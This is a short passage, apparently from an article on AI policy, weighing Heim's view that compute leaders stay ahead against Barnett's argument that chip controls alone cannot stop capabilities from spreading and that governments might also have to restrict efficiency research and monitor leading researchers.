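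The evidence therefore fits Heim's view that the companies with the most compute would stay ahead, but it suggests that older capabilities spread sooner than he calculated. Barnett thinks controlling chips won't be enough for governments that want to keep dangerous abilities from spreading at all. He argues that to restrain AI for more than a few months, they would probably also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. He suggests, among other measures, tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This might be feasible while few people can advance the frontier, but it would achieve much less if AI systems began to do the research.
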